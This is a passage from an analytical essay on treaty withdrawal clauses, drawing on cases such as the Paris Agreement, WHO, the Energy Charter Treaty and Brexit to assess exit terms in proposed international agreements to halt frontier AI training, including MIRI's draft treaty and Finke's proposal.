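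No lock-in delayed Trump's second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. He ordered it on January 20, 2025, the United States gave notice on January 27, and the withdrawal took effect on January 27, 2026. Even if a new three-year lock-in began when the United States rejoined, it would have run entirely under Biden, who did not want to leave, and ended in February 2024, before Trump's re-election.

A lock-in that starts when a treaty enters into force protects only the treaty's early years. If a state lost a vote on lifting an AI halt in the sixth year, it would only have to wait out the notice period before leaving. Drafters could instead start a new lock-in after each vote, so that no party could give notice for, say, eighteen months after losing one. However, a government that expected to lose could give notice before the vote.

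Trump's 2025 order also declared that the United States would consider its obligations ended as soon as it gave notice (Federal Register, 2025). Article 28 does not allow that, and the UN recorded the later date that the article requires. But the dispute had little practical importance because the Paris Agreement required so little of the United States in the meantime.

In January 2026 he also announced that the United States would leave the parent convention. The United Nations (2026) received the notice on February 27, so the exit will take effect on February 27, 2027. This exit may be harder to reverse than leaving the Paris Agreement, because the Senate approved the parent convention in 1992, whereas President Barack Obama joined Paris on his own authority. Only parties to the parent convention can belong to Paris. Lawyers quoted in Scientific American disagree about whether a future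 president could rejoin the convention without a new Senate vote. Some think the Senate's consent lapses when the country leaves. Others argue that if one president can take the country out alone, another can bring it back alone, since otherwise a president could permanently cancel an act of the Senate.

Other governments added little penalty to the delay. In February 2018 the European Commission said that the EU would not sign trade agreements with countries that had not ratified the Paris Agreement. In July 2025, with the second American withdrawal pending, the EU reached a tariff deal with Trump anyway.

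### The World Health Organization: a bill the United States did not pay

The WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause. WHO legal officer Steven Solomon told reporters in January 2026 that the drafters left one out in 1946 because they thought a universal organization would do more to stop the spread of disease (Cullinan, 2026, *Member States to Discuss US Withdrawal from WHO*). He said they instead gave members flexibility within the treaty.

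The United States is the only WHO member that has negotiated exit terms. When it joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, on condition that American financial obligations "shall be met in full for the organization's current fiscal year". The WHO accepted this.

Trump ordered a withdrawal from the WHO on January 20, 2025, and the American notice gave January 22, 2026, as the effective date. The United States had not paid its dues for 2024 or 2025. Cullinan put the debt at $260.6 million, while CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* put it at $278 million and quoted the State Department as saying that the United States would make no payments before leaving. The United States considered its withdrawal complete on January 22. Bloomberg Government's *US Walks Away From WHO Leaving Unpaid Tab of About $260 Million* (2026)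 reported that the Department of Health and Human Services announced that day that it had ended all funding and recalled its people from WHO offices.

The WHO has not agreed, and its website lists the American notification as pending before its governing bodies. Fierce Healthcare's *US to officially exit WHO despite unpaid fees totaling $260M* reports that the WHO has also called "current fiscal year" ambiguous, since it could include part or all of 2026, which would make the bill larger.

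In May 2026 a committee of the World Health Assembly, the WHO's meeting of member states, agreed to suspend the United States' vote from May 2027 if its dues remained unpaid. Gian Luca Burci, a former WHO legal counsel, told Health Policy Watch (*World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's*) that the WHO considers the United States a member until it pays. The United States then owed about $280 million, and there were no reports of a payment by December.

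Losing its vote is an effective penalty for a state only if it wants to vote. Iran was on the same list of debtors in May, owing $3.29 million, and paid enough to get off it before the committee decided. The United States had already withdrawn from every WHO leadership body and working group, so it lost nothing by ignoring the threat.

The 1948 condition also did not require the United States to continue its voluntary contributions, which made up much of the $1.284 billion it gave the WHO in 2022 and 2023. The WHO cut its next base budget by 21%, to $4.2 billion, and laid off nearly a quarter of its staff. Paying the arrears in full would have covered only a small part of the loss.

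Argentina also declared that it had left, although it had never reserved a right to do so. After a day of negotiation in May 2026, the Assembly declined to formally recognize the withdrawal and left its legal status unresolved (Sassmannshausen 2026, *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal From WHO*). The United States had reserved a right to leave but failed to meet its condition. Both governments have stopped taking part, but the WHO has not accepted either withdrawal.

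An exit fee in an AI halt would have the same problem if members had to pay it only on leaving. Members could instead pay a deposit when they join, held where they could not reach it, and lose it if they leave. Western governments showed in 2022 that this can work, when they froze roughly $300 billion in Russian central bank reserves held in their own financial systems. But the United States and China would probably refuse to place a comparable sum under someone else's control, and a deposit they would accept would be small beside the hundreds of billions of dollars companies already spend each year on AI data centers.

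### The Energy Charter Treaty: obligations that outlast membership

The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 protects foreign investment in energy. Western European governments wanted it mainly to protect their companies in the former Soviet Union. If a government expropriates an investor from another member country or treats it unfairly, the investor can take that government to international arbitration without going through local courts or asking its own government to act.

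Article 47 of the Energy Charter Treaty lets a party give notice of withdrawal five years after the treaty enters into force for it, and the exit takes effect a year after the notice. Its survival clause, one of the longest in any treaty, protects investments made before the exit for another twenty years.

Italy gave notice of withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty at the end of 2014, officially to save its membership contribution, and left on January 1, 2016. A few months before the notice, the British company Rockhopper Exploration had bought the rights to Ombrina Mare, an oil field off Italy's Adriatic coast. In December 2015, after strong local opposition, Italy's parliament reinstated a ban on new oil and gas projects within twelve nautical miles of the shore. Early in 2016 the government refused Rockhopper's application to produce oil. Italy had left the treaty by then, but Rockhopper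 could still bring a claim because it had invested before the exit.

In August 2022 an arbitration tribunal found that Italy had unlawfully expropriated the investment and ordered it to pay about €190 million plus interest. Campaigners against the treaty cited the award as proof that leaving did not free a country to set its own energy policy. Within months, several larger members, including France, Germany and Poland, announced that they would leave too.

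Italy never paid the award. In June 2025, at Italy's request, a review committee annulled the whole decision because one of the three arbitrators had failed to disclose an old criminal case against him in Italy. The ruling had nothing to do with the survival clause, and it left Rockhopper free to bring the same claim before a new tribunal. The clause still kept Italy answerable for something it did after leaving, and put it through years of litigation.

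The EU's members have tried to stop the survival clause from applying among themselves. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held in *Komstroy* that the treaty's arbitration clause does not apply when an investor from one EU country sues another EU country. In June 2024 the EU and every member except Hungary declared that the survival clause could not support such claims either, and they settled the text of an agreement to that effect. The EU gave notice of withdrawal the same week and left a year later.

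The EU members have a good argument that they can rule out future claims among themselves. Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets some of a treaty's parties change it among themselves if the treaty does not forbid this and the change does not affect the other parties' rights. It is much less clear that governments can cancel claims investors have already brought, and most arbitration tribunals have rejected the argument that the treaty never covered claims within the EU. Investors who won awards have therefore looked for assets outside the EU. Australia's High Court decided in 2023 that Spain could not use sovereign immunity to stop recognition of one of these awards. The agreement cannot bind Britain, which had left the EU, so it does not settle what happens to a British company such as Rockhopper.

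A survival clause in an AI halt would have the same weakness. It could keep one state from escaping its obligations immediately by withdrawing, but it would not stop the United States and China from releasing each other. This would matter little if they were the only parties. Under a wider halt, the remaining members would have to show that the release affected their own rights, which it plainly would if the halt existed to protect everyone from a dangerous system.

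Drafters would also have to choose which obligations survive a withdrawal. Continuing the cap on training for two years after an exit would in effect lengthen the notice period by two years. Continuing inspections would be more useful, because a state that was free to train again would still have to let others see what it was doing. North Korea's exit from the NPT instead left other states less able to see its nuclear activities.

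The Energy Charter's survival clause has some force because private companies with money at stake can enforce it without any government's permission. An AI halt would have no natural equivalent of these companies. If other governments had to enforce the surviving obligations, each would weigh its whole relationship with the departing state before acting.

### When a survival clause makes leaving more attractive

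Survival clauses are also common in bilateral investment treaties, which protect each country's investors in the other. Wu (2024) explains in *Strategized Exit* that a government triggers the clause only if it leaves unilaterally. If both governments agree to end or replace the treaty, the clause does not automatically apply.

Wu examined 473 treaties involving 112 countries over 50 years. Countries that mainly receive foreign investment were more likely to leave unilaterally when the withdrawal clause was longer, although one would expect a longer clause to discourage them. This was especially true if their economic growth was slowing.

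Wu argues that these governments are bargaining. After a unilateral exit, existing investors stay protected, so they have less reason to pull their money out, but the other country's future investors have no protection. This gives the other government a reason to negotiate a new treaty on better terms. Indonesia ended its 2005 treaty with Singapore in 2016, which triggered a ten-year survival clause, and the two countries signed a new treaty in 2018.

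The correlation does not prove that the longer clauses caused the exits. Treaties with long survival clauses may also be stricter in other ways that irritate the countries hosting the investment. But the mechanism is plausible, and drafters of an AI halt should take it seriously. A survival clause would make leaving easier if it let a departing state keep some benefits of membership for years, such as a right to inspect the other states' data centers. The surviving obligations would need to bind the departing state rather than the remaining members.

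Governments adjust exit terms to suit their treaty partner. Huikuri and Shim coded the exit clauses of 2,536 bilateral investment treaties. Some allow exit at any time, and others only after a lock-in of five years to several decades. The strictest can be ended only during a set window, and a government that misses it must wait through another full term. Treaties tend to bind both sides for longer when a democracy exports capital to an autocracy than when it exports capital to another democracy. Huikuri and Shim found no such pattern when the exporter was an autocracy.

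Their explanation is that democratic exporters want to bind governments they do not trust, but also know that their own voters may later want something different. Both parties get the same exit clause, so a government that wants a strict one for its partner must accept it too. American negotiators of an AI halt would face this problem acutely, because they would want China locked in for as long as possible but would have to persuade a Congress worried about falling behind to accept the same terms.

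### Article 50: two years to agree on terms

The European Union had no withdrawal clause until 2009. Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union now lets any member leave, without giving reasons, in accordance with its own constitutional requirements. Once the member gives notice, the EU must negotiate an agreement on the arrangements for its departure. Membership ends when that agreement enters into force or, if there is none, two years after the notice. The two years can be extended only if the departing state and all the other governments consent.

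Britain voted to leave the EU in June 2016 and gave notice on March 29, 2017. The British Parliament rejected the first withdrawal agreement three times, and the other members granted three extensions. Britain left on January 31, 2020, nearly three years after its notice. It then followed most EU rules for another eleven months without a vote on them.

Article 50 does not mention money, and Britain's legal duty to pay anything was doubtful. In March 2017 a House of Lords committee concluded that if Britain left without an agreement, the EU would have no enforceable claim against it. Some Brexit supporters wanted to test that conclusion.

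Britain agreed to pay anyway. The EU refused to negotiate before Britain gave notice, and then refused to discuss trade until there was progress on the money, the rights of EU citizens in Britain and the Irish border. In December 2017 the two sides agreed that Britain would pay into the EU budget until the end of 2020 much as if it were still a member, and would then cover its share of the EU's existing spending commitments, staff pensions and other liabilities. The British government first estimated the cost at £35 billion to £39 billion. By the end of 2023 it had paid about £24 billion, and the Treasury expected the final total to be around £30 billion.

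The deadline gave the EU much of its leverage. Britain did nearly half its trade with the other members, and if the two years ran out with no agreement, it would face tariffs and customs checks overnight. The EU would suffer too, but its economy was several times larger and 27 countries would share the damage. Both sides knew Britain had more to lose, which is why British governments that had threatened to leave without a deal kept asking for more time.

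Under an AI halt, the deadline would put pressure on the remaining members rather than the departing state. A state that had given notice would be free to train when the two years ended, with or without an agreement, so it would have good reason to negotiate slowly. A negotiated exit could still be useful if the treaty kept the departing state bound by the halt until the two sides agreed on terms. But the other members could then block its departure forever by refusing to agree, and few governments would accept that.

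### The cost in later treaties

A departing state also damages its relations with the remaining members, whatever the terms of the withdrawal clause. Schmidt's finding of a 7.9% fall in shared ratifications is the best available estimate of this damage.

Schmidt used difference-in-differences to compare fellow members with non-members across the 222 first exits, counting shared ratifications each year. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties that the United States had already joined, so Canada's count toward the United States that year was four.

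Suppose the average fellow member ratified 1.5 such treaties in a given period before an exit and 0.5 afterward, while the average non-member went from 1 to 0.5. Fellow members dropped by 1 and non-members by 0.5. The non-members' drop stands in for what would have happened without the exit, such as a general slowdown in treaty-making, so the estimated effect of the exit is the remaining drop of 0.5.

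The comparison is fair only if relations with the two groups would have followed the same trend without the exit. Schmidt therefore matched each fellow member with up to five non-members that had similar ratification records, trade with the departing state, national power and levels of democracy over the previous four years. Schmidt also reran the analysis as though each exit had happened two years earlier. A drop before the real announcement would have suggested that relations were already souring, but none appeared in the main results.

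Schmidt's explanation for this evidence is that governments react to promises broken to them, and much less to promises broken to others. The evidence counts against two common views of treaty withdrawal. If an exit merely reflected a relationship that had already gone bad, the decline should have started sooner. If it gave a state a general reputation for unreliability, non-members should have become warier too, which Schmidt did not find.

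The effect is real but small, ranging from a 5.3% drop one year after the exit to a 9.8% drop after four years. The average fellow member had been joining 2.1 treaties a year with the departing state, so a 7.9% drop means about one fewer treaty every six years.

Damage spread to other subjects after exits from economic and security treaties, but much less after exits from human rights and environmental ones. This makes sense because a departing trade or security partner can hurt the others directly. But the result rests mostly on economic treaties, and the spillover was weaker when Schmidt removed treaties that fell into both groups.

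Other members reacted more strongly when a major power left, when the treaty had at least 20 members, and when the treaty was the founding charter of an international organization.

Few of the exits concerned security, so Schmidt also closely studied one that did, France's 1966 withdrawal from NATO's agreement on the status of allied forces. President Charles de Gaulle had American troops told to leave France. NATO members then ratified fewer treaties with France until de Gaulle died in 1970, and ratifications were back at their old level by 1972. In the wider data, a change of leader made little difference, so the quick recovery may be peculiar to France.

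The data end in 2010, before Brexit and both American exits from the Paris Agreement. Only two of the 222 exits broke the treaty's notice terms. Schmidt argues that having so few such exits makes the estimate too low, which is probably right. Ratifications are also a crude measure of cooperation, because a count of treaties gives a convention on rice research the same weight as a military alliance.

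Schmidt (2024) argues in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law* that an exit also pushes the remaining members to reform the treaty so that cooperation can continue. After an exit from an AI halt, those reforms could tighten controls on supplies to the departing state, but they could equally raise the cap on training for everyone who stayed.

### Who could make a departing state pay

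Of these states, only Britain paid a large sum when it left, and it did so because it still wanted something the other members could refuse. The United States wanted nothing from the WHO that depended on paying its dues. Italy might have had to pay Rockhopper, because a company with a valid award can pursue a government's property in foreign courts, but the award was annulled.

The delay in the Paris Agreement was easier to impose than any payment because the UN only had to keep listing the United States as a member until the date set by Article 28. That was enough because the clause only had to preserve membership. If the halt required a state to leave its data centers idle, somebody would have to make sure that it did.

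A frontier state would still want mostly hardware from the others. American companies design the leading AI chips, but they rely on Taiwan to make most of them and on a Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest circuits. China has spent years trying to do without both. In principle, the smaller members of a halt could demand major concessions from either country. It is much less certain that Taiwan would cut off the United States, on which it depends for its defense. A departing state could also stockpile chips before it gave notice.

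## The MIRI draft treaty: leave, but give up the chips

A frontier state that leaves an AI halt already owns the chips it needs, so a fee or a delay may do little to stop it from training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would therefore make a departing state give up its chips. The paper comes from four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They think that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, could cause human extinction, and they want to postpone it until developers can build it safely, which could take decades.

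### What the draft limits

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Members would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need none. The limit for further training of an existing model would be lower, at 10^23 FLOP.

Developers have already passed these limits. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that about 30 models had exceeded 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Under the halt, people could keep using those models but could not train larger ones.

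Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a declared site where inspectors can monitor its use. At half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to perform 10^24 operations, while a data center with 100,000 would take less than six hours.

The draft also restricts research on training methods, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year.

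### Who can change the limits

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, governs the coalition and decides by consensus. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect once the Council agrees on it. Other parties may recommend amendments, which the Council must consider but need not adopt. All parties meet at a review conference every three years, but the draft gives the conference no power to change the text.

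A Coalition Technical Body handles the details, including the training caps. It can propose a new cap, which either Council member can veto. If inaction would create a security risk, the body's director can change a cap immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. This emergency power seems meant for tightening the halt. The body can also authorize exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP, subject to the same veto.

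The draft contains no test for when the halt should end. Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions, such as a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and strong controls on misuse, but leave the details open.

Lifting the halt therefore requires the United States and China to agree. Either can keep it in place alone, much as Russia preserved the ABM Treaty's limits in 2000 by refusing an American amendment. Members outside the Council have no vote, so the two governments could lift the halt over their objections, and a member that disagreed could do little except leave.

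### What a departing state must do

Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration, so no member can leave by waiting for it to expire. It then uses the extraordinary-events withdrawal clause from arms control treaties. Each state decides for itself whether such events have occurred and, unlike the ABM Treaty and the NPT, the draft doesn't require it to describe them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) also recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances. MIRI's draft has no lock-in period, so a government could give notice the day after it joined.

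The notice period is 12 months. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has the same period, while the Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days.

Unusually, the state must use those 12 months to help the other members certify that after leaving it will be "unable to develop, train, post-train, or deploy dangerous AI systems". Under their supervision, it must either move all its monitored chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips abroad, to a place under Council-approved control, or make them permanently inoperable. This applies to every cluster above the 16-chip limit, including those that only run existing models, so the state would lose most of its AI services as well as its ability to train models.

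The last paragraph keeps a former member exposed to "Protective Actions" under Article XII. That article lets any party act on credible evidence that a state, member or not, is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. Except in emergencies, the party should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, it may sabotage the project with cyber operations, seize chips or attack data centers. The action must be necessary and proportionate. The acting state must publish its aims, stop once the threat is over and not annex or permanently occupy territory. The other members promise not to retaliate.

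A former member could qualify as a target long before it came close to superintelligence. Article II presumes that unauthorized AI development above the draft's limits is aimed at superintelligence, and that presumption would apparently apply to a state that left and then trained a model the size of DeepSeek-R1.

### The case for disarming a state that leaves

Scher and colleagues think the agreement needs barriers to withdrawal because one state's exit could start a race. In a post about countries outside the agreement, MIRI adds that departing members would pose an outsized risk, since the coalition should include the countries with most of the world's AI hardware.

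MIRI acknowledges that its draft's disarmament terms go beyond anything it readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses. France's proposal for the NPT covered only what a departing state had acquired from others, whereas MIRI's draft would also take what the state had built for itself.

Scher and colleagues cite Resolution 1718, which imposed UN sanctions on North Korea, as precedent for keeping a state exposed to Protective Actions after it withdraws. The precedent is weak because the Security Council adopted those measures under the UN Charter and did not authorize force. Scher and colleagues also concede that the consequences North Korea faced did not stop its weapons program.

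Abecassis describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. The comparison works better for states that never joined than for states that leave. When France ordered American troops out in 1966, its NATO allies did not threaten French bases.

### Whether a great power would comply

For any state that wants more AI, lawful withdrawal is worse than membership. If China vetoed a higher training cap and the United States withdrew under Article XV, the United States would end its year of notice with no large AI clusters and no way to make advanced chips. Had it stayed, it could at least have kept running its existing models. A government that wanted to train beyond the cap would therefore keep its chips despite the duty to remove them, or accuse a rival of material breach and suspend the agreement.

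Past behavior gives little reason to expect a withdrawing country to comply. The United States left the World Health Organization without paying a bill of about $260 million, and giving up its AI data centers would cost more than a thousand times as much.

The draft would also deal poorly with a refusal by either leading member. A state that has given notice remains on the Council until its exit takes effect. The Council needs consensus to order a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site), and apparently also to approve a destination for the chips or to find that a member has violated the agreement. The draft does not bar a state from voting on its own conduct. The United States or China, unlike a smaller member, could therefore veto a finding that it was in breach.

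It is also unclear what happens if the chips are still in place after the 12 months. Article XV imposes a duty during the notice period but doesn't make the exit depend on meeting it. The state might leave on schedule and be liable for the breach, or it might still be a member, as the WHO considers the United States to be. Drafters could settle this by making an exit take effect only after inspectors certify that the chips are gone.

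The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which 100,000 H100s running at half speed could perform in roughly four months. A state with that many chips could finish three such runs during the one-year notice period if it refused to give up its chips and expelled the inspectors on the day it gave notice.

Scher and colleagues write that a state might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments destroyed existing chips and the factories that make them, but that leaving the chips in existence could make breakout time very short. They accept this risk to preserve the benefits of current AI, and rely on verification and the other members' willingness to enforce the agreement.

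The duty to disarm could still give the remaining members an early test of a departing state's intentions. Under an ordinary withdrawal clause, they may have to guess at those intentions for the whole notice period. If a state leaving under Article XV has not started dismantling its clusters within a few weeks, it very likely intends to keep them. The test would be clearer if the treaty set a schedule, for example requiring the state to shut down a quarter of its clusters within thirty days.

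### Force against a state that has left

Article XII rests on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, but far fewer accept force against a danger that could be months or years away. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from building nuclear weapons, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a violation of the Charter.

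A treaty cannot change this by itself, because Article 103 of the Charter gives Charter obligations priority over those in any other agreement. Article XII is meant to avoid the conflict by having the parties agree that a proper Protective Action does not count as aggression. That could stop members from objecting or retaliating, but under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it cannot bind non-members without their consent.

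The case against a former member is somewhat stronger, because the state accepted Article XV when it joined, and Article 70 of the Vienna Convention allows a treaty to impose obligations that outlast membership. The remaining members could argue that the state had consented in advance. But the state would reply that it had withdrawn its consent, and that no consent could override the Charter anyway.

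Cyprus shows how badly such arrangements can go. In a 1960 treaty, it accepted that Britain, Greece and Turkey could each take action to restore its constitutional order. Turkey relied on that treaty when it invaded in 1974. Lawyers still dispute whether "action" included force, and Turkish troops are still on the island. MIRI's draft is much clearer about force and forbids permanent occupation, but like the 1960 treaty, it lets the state that wants to attack judge the evidence first. The Council reviews the action only afterward, and the United States or China could probably veto any criticism of its own attack.

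Scher and colleagues note that the Security Council could authorize force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. That might work against a small state if none of the five permanent members objected, but the legal authority would come solely from the Council, not from the treaty. The United States or China could veto any such authorization against itself.

The military precedents in the draft's notes have a similar limitation. They include the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the June 2025 strikes on Iran, and the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges. None of these targets had nuclear weapons. Bombing American or Chinese data centers would risk nuclear war, so a threat to do it is hard to believe, though a threat of covert sabotage is more credible.

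States may be able to make that threat without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that major powers may soon deter one another from destabilizing AI projects because each can sabotage the others'. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers this a possible default and describes an escalation from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centers. If so, Article XII gives governments few powers they don't already have. Its value would come from warning a departing state what could provoke an attack, and from the other members' promise to stay out of the fight.

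### Barriers that need no cooperation

Scher and colleagues list three stronger barriers that they left out of the draft to keep it minimal. American and Chinese officials could install off-switches in each other's clusters, which would let either side permanently shut down the other's chips. Members could require all new AI chips to have locks that stop them from working unless several governments keep renewing their licenses. Or they could put important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. Any of these would let the remaining members disarm a departing state without its help.

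Licenses look the most promising. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a system in which a cryptographic key unlocks a set amount of computation. Once the chip has used it up, the chip shuts down or slows until its operator obtains a new key. If each key needed approval from both Washington and Beijing, either could disable a departing rival's chips by refusing to approve a new one. An off-switch is more dangerous because its effect is immediate and permanent, and in a crisis each side might fear that the other would use it first. Both devices would give a foreign government power over a large part of a country's economy, including AI services unrelated to the halt.

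The technology is also not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares 20 hardware-level mechanisms and finds enforcement built into chips among the least mature. It cites one estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. Until then, chips already in data centers would need retrofitting or close monitoring.

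A country that makes its own chips could also stop installing the locks. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes tamper-resistant processors that enforce agreed rules inside AI devices, acknowledges that no mechanism could prevent this. But the country would have to build up a stock of unlocked chips before it could train at scale. Hardware locks could therefore turn a sudden exit into one that takes years, which would help the other members much more than a longer notice period.

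Placing chips in third countries needs no new technology, but it needs a host that both powers trust and that could resist pressure from either. Few countries qualify. The host would also gain a lot of bargaining power over both powers.

### The "undercooked" objection

When MIRI announced the draft online, one reader called the withdrawal terms "undercooked" and asked which superpower would give an international body power it could never take back. The reader pointed out that after the Second World War, the Soviet Union had rejected even a plan for the United States to hand over its nuclear weapons to the United Nations.

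Scher replied that governments would negotiate this article at length. Scher had little confidence in the draft's terms because the team lacked expertise in such clauses, but thought the incentives mattered more than the wording. The draft assumes that at least some world leaders are already very worried about superintelligence. A country that joined would get chips to run existing models, while one that stayed out would either go without chips or risk having the coalition disrupt its AI projects. Under those conditions, neither refusing to sign nor withdrawing would look attractive.

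This is a good answer for most countries, because they buy their chips from abroad. It is less convincing for the United States and China. Chips wear out and become obsolete, as MIRI notes, and the supply chain depends on a few companies in several countries, so even the United States would suffer if the others cut it off. But a cutoff would take years to have its full effect, while a training run takes months.

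The reply also depends on leaders staying worried. A government that gives notice has probably stopped believing in the danger, or has come to fear a rival's AI more than its own. The withdrawal clause has to work in that situation. Another critic, who prefers a slower, more controlled buildup of AI to a complete halt, strongly favored making regimes of this kind harder to leave, reporting that they often broke down in war games. That supports MIRI's decision to add barriers, even if the ones in Article XV are unlikely to keep a great power from leaving.

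### Withdrawal in other draft treaties

MIRI's technical governance team also wrote an earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft's withdrawal article is almost identical, but the institutions around it are quite different. Its 15-member Executive Council consists of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten members that the parties elect. The Council makes most decisions by majority, including changes to the training cap. Ten members are enough for a meeting, so six votes could raise the cap. Amendments to the main text still need the acceptance of every party.

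Under this version, the United States or China could lose a vote, and neither could veto a challenge inspection or a finding of violation. The duty to surrender chips would therefore have more force than in the later draft, where MIRI moved away from a strong central authority and gave more of the work to American and Chinese intelligence services. That change probably makes the agreement more acceptable to both powers, but it lets each of them block collective action against itself while it withdraws.

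The outvoted state could also be one that wanted the halt to continue. If a majority voted to raise the cap, that state could leave in protest, but it would lose its own chips without restraining anyone else.

The earlier draft has another barrier that applies before any country gives notice. Transfers of chipmaking equipment between members need approval, which depends partly on how likely the receiving country is to withdraw. This resembles the conditions nuclear suppliers can attach to exports. The approval rule would do little about equipment a country already has, but it could keep other members from becoming frontier states.

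Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 *Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* also starts with a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP. An international agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The withdrawal clause closely follows the ABM Treaty's, including the six months' notice. A departing state keeps its hardware and faces no special penalty, so one that disagreed with the agency could resume training after half a year. Governments would find these terms much easier to accept than MIRI's.

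*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a conditional treaty instead of a general halt. AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, would examine each model above a training threshold, and member states would have to pause its development if the risk was unacceptable. The paper proposes no withdrawal terms. If the treaty had none either, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention would create a presumption that no party could leave, which on paper is stricter than MIRI's draft. But a government might have little need to leave, since it could press its own institute to approve the model it wanted.

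## Finke's proposal: four months' notice

In a 2026 workshop paper, Lennart Finke of ETH Zürich recommends that a departing state give four months' notice and be allowed to keep its chips. MIRI's draft would make the state wait twelve months and give up its chips. MIRI worries mainly about a member leaving in order to race, whereas Finke worries more about a country outside the agreement catching up while the members hold back.

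### What Finke assumes and recommends

Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement that caps training computation, as MIRI's draft does. Some countries outside the agreement could still develop frontier AI, though with much less capacity. No member could switch off another's chips, so governments would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke also assumes that governments see AI as about as dangerous as nuclear war looked in the 1960s, and that American models stay about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

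Such a cap would not stop AI progress altogether, because developers could keep improving their data and methods. Finke expects the members to raise the cap in steps, and most of the paper is about the test they should apply before each step. That test is separate from the lifting rule, which determines who decides.

Finke looked for such tests in earlier agreements on weapons, climate change and the ozone layer, and found that none states criteria for ending the treaty. They mainly deal with states that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its aim. Some, including the NPT and the 1991 START treaty, had a fixed initial term, but a date is not a test of whether the danger has passed. Arms control may have had little need for such a test, since nobody expected nuclear weapons to become safe. An AI halt is meant to allow time for safety research, so its members would need some way to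 tell when that research had succeeded.

Finke's agreement would run for five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for raising the cap. These would have to address AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society, and would need the members' acceptance. If the members could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. Any member could withdraw at any time on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

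The proposal leaves unclear what happens if the members cannot agree on an extension either. The agreement would presumably lapse, so a government that wanted to train could end it after five years by refusing every proposal. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could decide instead. That would take the veto away from small members, but the United States and China would almost certainly insist on being in the group.

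### Low accuracy, high sovereignty

Finke grades each way of relaxing or leaving the agreement on four criteria, in descending order of importance: accuracy, preservation of sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether the members have dealt with the dangers of AI.

Withdrawal for extraordinary events gets a low grade for accuracy because a state may leave when it thinks its interests are in jeopardy, which can happen without any progress on safety. In the case Finke has in mind, a member leaves because an outsider is catching up, so the restrictions end just as the danger is growing. The clause also gets a low grade for verifiability and a medium one for precedent, partly because of disputes like the one over North Korea.

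The withdrawal clause gets a high grade for sovereignty because each government decides for itself when to leave. Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI faster than about most other subjects, and thinks a state with no plausible way out is more likely to violate the agreement. Little would stop that state from doing so if nobody can disable its chips.

Finke ranks accuracy first but recommends a clause that scores badly on it, because the clause has a different purpose from the conditions for raising the cap. Those conditions apply if the halt has worked, while the clause protects members if an outsider threatens to overtake them. If no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier, Finke would drop the clause, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the controversial exits from the ABM Treaty and the NPT.

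The Washington treaty only weakly supports this, since any party could end it for everyone, as Japan did. Its record better supports a long lock-in period than a treaty with no exit.

Finke also thinks every country able to host frontier AI would probably join, because the members would press them to. In that case, Finke's reasoning implies that the treaty should omit the clause. But negotiators would have to decide whether to include it before they knew who would join.

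General treaty law offers only a partial backup. Finke suggests that an outsider's realistic chance of overtaking the members could count as a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. But governments that had debated this scenario could hardly claim that it was unforeseen. A written clause would be safer, and it could be narrower than the usual formula, with an outsider's large data center as the only ground for leaving. The escalator clause in the 1936 naval treaty dealt with outsiders in a similar way without anyone having to leave.

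### The race against construction

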